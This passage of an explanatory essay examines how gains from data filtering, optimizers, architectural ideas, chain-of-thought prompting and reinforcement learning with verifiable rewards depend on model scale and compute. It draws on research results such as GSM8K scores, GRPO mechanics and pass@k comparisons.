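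Mohri and colleagues even trained models on deliberate junk, extra web pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. Shuffling leaves little information except which words occur together. The added text made the smallest model worse, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model was better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them. The researchers' explanation is that a large enough model can handle bad text separately from good text and still learn something from it, whereas in a small model the two compete for limited capacity.

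The reversal also depends on text being scarce. Discarding pages only does harm once the model has trained on the remaining text so many times that it has little more to learn from it, and this point comes later with a larger pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the raw text outperformed text selected by one of the standard filters. It needed about three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through a sample of 10 billion.

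Mohri and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, that the raw version of a 240-trillion-token archive will overtake that filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less. The archive is also 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested, so the date of any crossover is very uncertain. Filtering still helps at current compute budgets, but its benefit falls as those budgets grow.

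Optimizers may show the same pattern. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and the standard one is AdamW. Inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these rivals with AdamW on models from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters.

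Many of the claimed gains reflected poor tuning of AdamW, the optimizer used for comparison. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and correcting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. The best rivals, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of treating each number separately. Against a well-tuned AdamW, they were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The comparison counts only training tokens, and the matrix calculations can add almost 10 per cent to the computation in each step, so there may have been no saving left at the largest size.

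Not every optimizer behaves this way. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that methods using only the sign of each update could beat AdamW when each training step covered a lot of text, but that they lost this advantage in larger models. MARS, another rival to AdamW, kept its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD hardly changed with scale.

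Poor settings may also explain the decline for Muon and Soap. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the matrix methods keep their advantage as models grow, provided the learning rate and related settings change correctly with the model's width and depth. This is relevant to the result of Wen and colleagues, who searched exhaustively for good settings only up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated to 1.2 billion, the size at which the advantage had nearly gone. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a version of Muon, so at least one company with a lot of money at stake expected a benefit at scale. The results for optimizers are mixed, and a gain that shrinks with scale is a plausible reading of them. The evidence for a shrinking gain is stronger for data filtering, because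 raw text overtook filtered text within the experiments.

### Sorting ideas by their need for compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort the best-known ideas into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which help a great deal at high compute but help little or do some harm at low compute. They took their estimates of the gains mostly from the papers that introduced the ideas.

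| Idea | Class | Estimated gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50-fold |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11-fold |
| Sparse attention, which looks at only some of the earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8 to 7-fold |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | None |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7-fold |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67-fold |
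| FlashAttention, which rearranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory | Independent | None, but 2 to 4 times faster |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable ideas tend to be compute-dependent, but their evidence for the Transformer does not quite fit the definition. The lower figure of 20 comes from the original 2017 translation experiments, in which the smaller Transformer trained on 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The gain was therefore already very large in a very small run, although it grows with scale, as in the LSTM comparison.

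Sanderson and colleagues also trained two models patterned on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold efficiency gain in the smaller model. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made that model less efficient, multiplying its efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52 respectively. In the larger model these figures rose to 0.93 and 0.96, and they take this as confirmation that the two methods depend on compute.

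The same experiments give reasons for doubt. The combined gain from the three supposedly scale-independent ideas fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. Every result moved closer to 1, whichever class the idea was in, so the larger model may have been less sensitive to any of these changes over 50,000 steps. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention also conflicts with the paper's definition, which should give a gain above 1 because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified large model (3.42 against 3.54).

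Multi-query attention is the most interesting of these cases because it mainly helps when a model generates text, not during training. While generating text, a Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. It normally keeps a separate record for each attention head, the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens in parallel. With multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one record, which divides the memory needed by the number of heads.

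A small model has little need for its attention heads to share one record of the text. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of width 768, needs about 38 megabytes for the record of a full 1,024-token text, if each number takes two bytes. GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, needs nearly 10 gigabytes for its full 2,048 tokens, and a company serving many users at once needs that much for each of them. Sharing one record among GPT-3's 96 heads would cut this to about 0.1 gigabytes. Sharing slightly reduces quality, but later versions of the method mostly recovered the loss.

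Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that the experiments do not test the dependence on compute that Sanderson and colleagues claim. Multi-query attention is meant to make a model cheaper to run, but they measured its effect on training loss. It was also the only compute-dependent idea they reported testing in the version Greenblatt criticized. The revised paper adds sparse attention but still does not measure how the saving in running costs changes with model size.

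Greenblatt also questioned whether ideas that help large models have to be found by experimenting on large models. Researchers can calculate the memory saving in a large model with simple arithmetic, as in the GPT-3 example, without building the model. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from experiments that used about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. But these are three famous successes, and large gains are probably the easiest to spot in small tests, so less obvious ideas may well be harder to find that way.

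The dates support Greenblatt on multi-query attention. Noam Shazeer published it in 2019, the year before GPT-3, and measured a twelvefold speedup in the part of a small translation model that writes the output. Developers had little use for the idea until their models grew and memory became a serious constraint. Large models such as PaLM and Falcon then used it, years after it was published.

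## Why step-by-step prompting fails on weak models

The Transformer and mixture of experts help more as compute grows, but both already helped in small experiments. Step-by-step prompting seems to depend more strictly on scale, because it lowers the scores of weak models.

Step-by-step prompting is technically called chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer alone, a model gave 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

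In the first form of the method, the researchers put eight example problems with worked solutions before each question. For comparison, they used examples that gave only the answers. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step", with no examples, was enough for the method to work on the largest models.

Step-by-step prompting helps because of what the steps contain. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 14.3 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. It solved 6.4 per cent when researchers had it write a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and 6.1 per cent when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. So the model has to write useful steps before it answers, and a model that writes bad ones has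 little to gain.

### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues at Google tested five families of models. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The GPT-3 models are later versions that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, and their sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer (% correct) | Chain of thought (% correct) |
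|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
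| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. The threshold appears to be lower, since in their results the method tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. It went from hurting to helping somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and they tested only one model in that range, UL2, whose score hardly changed.

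The harm to small models was real but small in absolute terms, because they could solve almost nothing either way. PaLM's drop at 8 billion parameters amounts to about ten questions out of 1,319, which could be chance, but all seven models below 10 billion parameters got worse, which is harder to attribute to chance. The drop could be larger on easier problems, because small models could solve more of them directly. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 13.5 per cent of one-step problems directly and only 3.9 per cent with a chain of thought.

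The researchers found that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought. They were weak at arithmetic and often repeated themselves or wandered without giving a final answer that could be scored. Larger models made subtler mistakes. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter model, 20 were misunderstandings like this one and 18 were missing steps. The largest model corrected many of both kinds.

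### One wrong step is enough

A simple model shows why the method can turn from harmful to very useful as models improve. Suppose a problem takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability s, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The chain then succeeds with probability s^k. For a problem with eight steps:

- if s is 0.6, the chain succeeds about 2 per cent of the time;
- if s is 0.9, it succeeds about 43 per cent of the time;
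- if s is 0.98, it succeeds about 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model gets each of k steps right with probability s, independently of the others, and is right with probability d when it answers directly. Step-by-step prompting then helps only if s^k > d, or s > d^(1/k). If direct answers are right 5 per cent of the time and the chain has eight steps, s must be above 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69, so a model that gets only 60 per cent of steps right does better answering directly.

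If a typical GSM8K problem is assumed to take four steps, PaLM's chain-of-thought scores imply a step accuracy of about 0.45 at 8 billion parameters, 0.74 at 62 billion and 0.87 at 540 billion. The smallest PaLM would have needed 0.47 for chain-of-thought to match answering directly. These values are worked backwards from the scores, so they only illustrate the step-accuracy model.

A better test is to make the steps more reliable without changing the language model. Wei and colleagues did this by having a program redo the arithmetic in each model's equations. On MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, UL2 solved 16.6 per cent directly, 19.1 per cent with a chain of thought, and 42.7 per cent when the program also redid the arithmetic. So this 20-billion-parameter model could already set up many of the problems correctly but often got the arithmetic wrong. On GSM8K, the program raised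 UL2's score only to 6.9 per cent, presumably because the main difficulty there is understanding the question.

The same formula can be rearranged to find how long a chain a model can manage, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does for long tasks in general. If p is the accuracy per step, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 34 at 98 per cent and 69 at 99 per cent. The paper also notes that the assumptions fail for real models, whose accuracy changes over a long task and which sometimes correct their own mistakes.

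Self-correction can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a multi-step problem. If a model gets 60 per cent of its steps right and corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 80 per cent, and its chance of getting eight steps in a row right rises from about 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. Self-correction should help strong models more than weak ones, because a model that can't do a sum is probably also bad at detecting a mistake in it.

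The formula also treats the number of steps as fixed, but a model can divide the same problem into fewer or more steps. Smaller steps are easier, but using more of them creates more chances for error. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the best chain length from a theoretical model and predicts that it gets shorter as language models become more capable. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters did best on GSM8K with three steps and much worse with four, while models with 14 and 32 billion parameters lost little from extra steps. Some of the smaller model's drop may have occurred because harder problems tend to produce longer chains.

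### Other methods have other thresholds

Jason Wei also led a wider survey of abilities that appear only in larger models, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The survey counts a technique as "emergent" if it has no effect, or makes results worse, until the model is large enough. It lists the smallest model in which researchers had seen each technique work.

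| Technique | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for adding 8-digit numbers | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Using supplied documents to check facts | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Asking a model whether its own answer is true | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, mathematics problems | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
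| Chain of thought without examples | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Explanations added to the examples in a prompt | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

A scratchpad is where a model writes intermediate results, such as the digits and carries of a long addition. This is also step-by-step reasoning, yet it worked in a model 1,700 times smaller than the one listed for mathematics problems. Addition repeats the same few simple operations, so a small model can do each of them reliably. A word problem also requires the model to interpret the situation described and choose what to calculate.

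Besides being tested on a different task, the scratchpad models had been fine-tuned to write the steps. A prompt can only draw on skill that the model already has. Training made a difference on GSM8K too. The OpenAI researchers who created that set in 2021 fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters to solve its problems. The model got 20.6 per cent right when it wrote out its steps and 5.2 per cent when it gave only the answer. A year later, step-by-step prompting lowered the score of a GPT-3 model of about the same size.

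The threshold almost disappears when models are trained on a simple enough task. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models with about a million parameters, far too few to reason in ordinary language. They learned to solve problems about trees (branching diagrams) by repeatedly crossing out branches that could not contain the answer.

Even with prompting alone, the model size needed varied by task. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a chain of thought raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 2.6 per cent to about 18 per cent on joining the last letters of two words, but slightly lowered its score on GSM8K. The claim that the method needs a model of 100 billion parameters therefore applies to difficult problems, prompting without training, and the models of 2022.

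### Loss as a better guide than size

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how good a model is, since it doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using pretraining loss instead. The researchers, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training.

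On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which included GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. At the same loss, models of different sizes had about the same score. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none of them did clearly better than guessing on those four benchmarks.

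If loss is what matters, there is no fixed size threshold, because a small model can make up for its size by reading more. By the DeepMind formula used earlier, a model trained on ten times as much text as GPT-3 would need only about 7 billion parameters, instead of 175 billion, to reach the same predicted loss of 2.00. (That loss can't be compared with the threshold of 2.2, because loss depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens.)

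The evidence for step-by-step prompting is indirect, because Du and colleagues ran GSM8K only with chain-of-thought prompts and never compared them with direct answers. Their threshold is where a model begins to solve problems using chain-of-thought prompts, which need not be where those prompts start to beat direct answers.

Later work has also found exceptions to the link between loss and ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes a 2025 case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower its loss without getting better at arithmetic. Loss is probably a better guide to ability than size when developers train all the models on the same data, as Du and colleagues did, and less reliable for comparing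 models from different developers.

### Could the metric create the threshold?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden improvements come from the way researchers score the answers. A model that adds two four-digit numbers gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily, its score on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many token edits each answer needed, the sudden jumps became fairly smooth curves.

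Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that 2724, given as the sum of 4237 and 5487, is only one token away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. They also think the new curves still contain jumps. Du and colleagues tested the objection on two multiple-choice examinations by measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to the same value of about 2.2, but neither examination involved a chain of thought.

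The largest comparison in the survey favours gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K. But their sample mixes models with very different training, and if these models had sharp thresholds at different sizes, averaging them would also produce a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile gradual change with sudden jumps. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, and near the critical size some failed while others succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a series with only one model of each size, which was usually all that existed in 2022, could appear to jump.

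For chain-of-thought prompting, Schaeffer's argument is almost the same as the step-accuracy model. In that model, the accuracy of each step, s, rises gradually, but the chance of getting all k steps right, s^k, rises steeply. The score counts only complete solutions, and partial credit would not help someone who wants to know how many pieces of wire they will get. Even if the argument is right, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting still depends on scale, because the chain and the direct answer are scored the same way and the chain does worse below the break-even point.

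The argument does make the success of whole chains on larger models unsurprising. A researcher who graded the individual steps of small models could have seen them improving, and might have predicted when whole chains would begin to work. Scale is therefore a weaker excuse for discovering the method late. A team that tried it on an 8-billion-parameter model and looked only at final answers had good reason to give up. A team that read the steps might have decided to try again on a larger model, though it would have needed some reason to be interested in the steps.

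### How far the threshold has fallen

Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters now benefit greatly from step-by-step prompting. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models and limited their direct answers on GSM8K to 32 tokens, which left no room to work out the problem.

| Model | Direct answer on GSM8K (% correct) | Chain of thought (% correct) |
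|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.1 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 13.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 39.9 | 93.8 |

The smallest of these models solves far more problems with a chain of thought than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did in 2022. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, using a chain of thought added between 0 and 4.6 percentage points, which is consistent with it helping mainly on problems that must be solved in steps.

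Kurtulush's results also suggest that a size threshold remains in programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, step-by-step prompting lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 28.7 points and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's by 23.2. But when both answered directly, the smaller model scored 74.4 per cent and the larger 62.2, which is odd for two models of the same family. Differences in how the models laid out their code may explain part of the reversal. Size alone does not account for the harm, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 9.1 points.

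A larger study found that harm to the smallest models has become rare. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The median score on GSM8K was 25.9 per cent for direct answers and 91.9 per cent with a chain of thought. They also compared eight series whose models differed only in size. A chain of thought made the smallest model less accurate in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and how they obtained the direct answers.

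Getting a direct answer from a modern model is difficult. Even when told never to show any working, the 29 models replied at length about a third of the time. Ariel and colleagues therefore began each answer for the model and cut the answer off after 16 tokens. Otherwise, a model may reason even in the "direct" condition, which makes the measured gain from step-by-step prompting too small. This problem probably had little effect on the 2022 results, because the direct prompts used then included examples that gave only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues added five such examples, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 44 to 4 per cent.

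The benefit also shrinks for the strongest models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the most accurate one in the study, got 90.2 per cent of a sample of GSM8K problems right without any working, so a chain of thought added only 6.1 points. On harder competition problems it still added 15 points. The method is most useful when a model can manage each step but not the whole problem at once, and the problems that meet this condition get harder as models improve.

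*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that the model size needed to benefit from step-by-step prompting keeps falling because developers understand the methods better and fine-tune models for chain-of-thought reasoning. Some small models have learned this reasoning from the outputs of larger ones. A modern 8-billion-parameter model has therefore had training that the 8-billion-parameter PaLM lacked, so gains in modern small models do not show that earlier ones could have benefited.

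Meta also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used for GPT-3, and over five times that used for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, which marked the threshold in the 2022 survey. This Llama is well past the break-even point on GSM8K, so the compute threshold may have fallen too, but we can't tell from its score by how much. A small model that benefits from step-by-step prompting is cheap to run but may still have been expensive to train.

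## Why reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a capable base model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model on its own output, so a weak model may have little to learn from. More training alone may therefore not get a weak model past the threshold that limits step-by-step prompting.

### One training step

The technical name for reinforcement learning on checkable answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, a widely used version, one step works like this:

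1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say 16, each with its own reasoning. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checking program gives a reward of 1 to each answer with the correct final result and 0 to the others. It ignores the reasoning.
3. The algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of the group by calculating A = (r − mean) / sd, where sd is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
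4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive A become more probable and those in answers with a negative A become less probable. A cap keeps any one step from changing the model much.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 are right.

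If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

The formula has no sharp threshold, and a patient developer could make up for a weak model by drawing more answers. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, one correct answer takes about 1,000 attempts on average, a hundred times as many as at 10 per cent. In practice this can look like a threshold because, as with step-by-step prompting, success rates rise steeply with step accuracy. On an eight-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step from 42 to 75 per cent raises the success rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

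Only a success rate of zero rules out progress. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Davis and Recht with a proof that no algorithm of this family can improve a model that never answers correctly.

Developers can also waste fewer attempts. *MiMo* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a model with 7 billion parameters, describes two methods. The team sampled extra answers and discarded every problem that the model always or never solved. In programming tasks, a solution normally earns a reward only if it passes every test. The team instead gave partial credit for passing the easier tests, because the model might otherwise never have received any reward on the hardest problems.

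### When the reward favours a bad method

A base model that finds some correct answers may still not be capable enough, since a poor method can also produce them. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that a weak base model can lead reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to settle permanently on such a method.

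In their small example, a model receives the number 1 or 2 with equal probability, then writes two numbers, each also 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1" but accepts "2, 2" only if the model received a 1. Always writing 1s is therefore right every time, while always writing 2s is right half the time.

Suppose the model at first writes 1 with probability p at each position, whatever number it received. If its first number is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second must also be 1. If its first number is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The reward therefore favours writing 1 only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. A model that starts above one third ends up right every time, but one that starts below it gets stuck always writing 2s, even though the better method is just as easy to carry out.

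The weaker model fails because it carries out the rest of the solution so badly that taking the right first step makes success less likely. More sampling would not help, because in this analysis the model already keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, so it always has rewards to learn from.

Whether real models get stuck like this depends on the problem. In ordinary mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the final answer less likely to be right, so the reward favours correct steps. For these problems, Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of training steps grows at most with the square of the number of reasoning steps. The bad case is a puzzle in which a solution with one mistake does no better than one with ten. If the model must work out which of d digits to include in a calculation, and any mistake leaves it with a 50% chance of being right, the advantage of a correct choice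 can be as small as 1 in 2^(d−1), or about one in 500,000 with 20 digits.

### Failed starts on small models

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested an early relative of RLVR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote solutions to a set of problems, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and repeated the process with the improved version. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there, so that it could also learn from the problems it had failed.

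When GPT-J added numbers by writing out the digits and carries, it at first got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right. After one round it got 32 per cent right, and after sixteen rounds it got 89.5 per cent of sums of one to five digits right. Without the hints, it did badly on sums of each length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. A model can therefore start with almost no success on the hard problems, provided that the set also includes problems it can solve. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose less, from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent.

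The same method did not work on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, even for arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that a model must perform above chance in the first round and so must be big enough to have some ability to reason. They mention the failure in a single sentence and don't say which size of GPT-2 they used. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 was probably big enough to learn the sums, since the 40-million-parameter scratchpad model had learned written addition from worked examples, but it could not produce enough correct examples of its own when prompted.

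DeepSeek ran into a similar problem while developing DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its first attempts used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning to solve more problems.

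DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters and saw large gains from reinforcement learning alone. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and advised other researchers to use large ones. The evidence does not fully support that advice, because the models differed in pretraining as well as size.

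Reinforcement learning was cheap for a company that already had a good base model. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning and the data for R1 at $294,000. The final training run of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, cost about $5.6 million, or 19 times as much. Neither figure includes earlier experiments or salaries. RLVR therefore fits the pattern of a cheap idea that needs an expensive model, at least at this scale.

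### Same size, different habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning and got very different results. Both models have about 3 billion parameters. They played Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

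Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen's answers started getting much longer around step 30, and its accuracy rose as they did.

The researchers traced the difference to four habits in the models' written reasoning:

- checking a result;
- abandoning an approach that is failing;
- setting an intermediate goal;
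- working backwards from the target.

Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning began, and Llama mostly didn't. Size alone does not produce them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 showed them more than the small Llama but less than the small Qwen, and rarely abandoned a failing approach. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful answers, so a model that never backtracks gets no reward for backtracking.

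To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With this "priming", Llama matched or overtook Qwen. The habits mattered more than the correctness of the examples, since solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Extra length alone did not help. When meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning, Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35 per cent.

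A further experiment added examples of the habits to the pretraining data. The team searched mathematical web text for documents that showed the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite those documents as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text, Llama improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Training on a control set of the same size and format, but with few of the habits, made little difference.

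Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3. But larger models prepared the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote the priming examples, and the larger Qwen model sorted and rewrote the web text. Still, if priming works as well with wrong solutions as with right ones, people could presumably have written suitable examples by hand, had they known which habits to include.

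This evidence comes from one game and two families of small models. Checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown, where a player searches through many combinations, but other habits may matter more in other tasks. Still, the experiments are better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison about what a base model needs, because they changed the habits while keeping the model's size fixed.

### Does the training add ability?

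If a model's score rises after RLVR, it may have learned to do something new, or it may only do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. If RLVR only sharpens, the base model's existing abilities limit what the training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for sharpening by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new problems from the same collection.

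| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each gets 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in other model families and in programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that current RLVR gives a model no fundamentally new way of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

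Lucky guessing was not the main explanation for the base model's success, although about a thousand blind guesses would often hit an AIME answer. The researchers checked this by reading the reasoning behind the rare successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, it had written at least one valid solution to 24. On the hardest AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, with one further case too ambiguous to count.

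Alternatively, the decline may come from training too long on problems the model can already solve, which makes its answers less varied. In the table, nearly all the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly fallen. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only about 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in every attempt and finds that some become solvable during ordinary RLVR, including problems from a separate test set. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier problems could lower it. An overall fall in pass@256 can therefore hide gains on the hardest problems.

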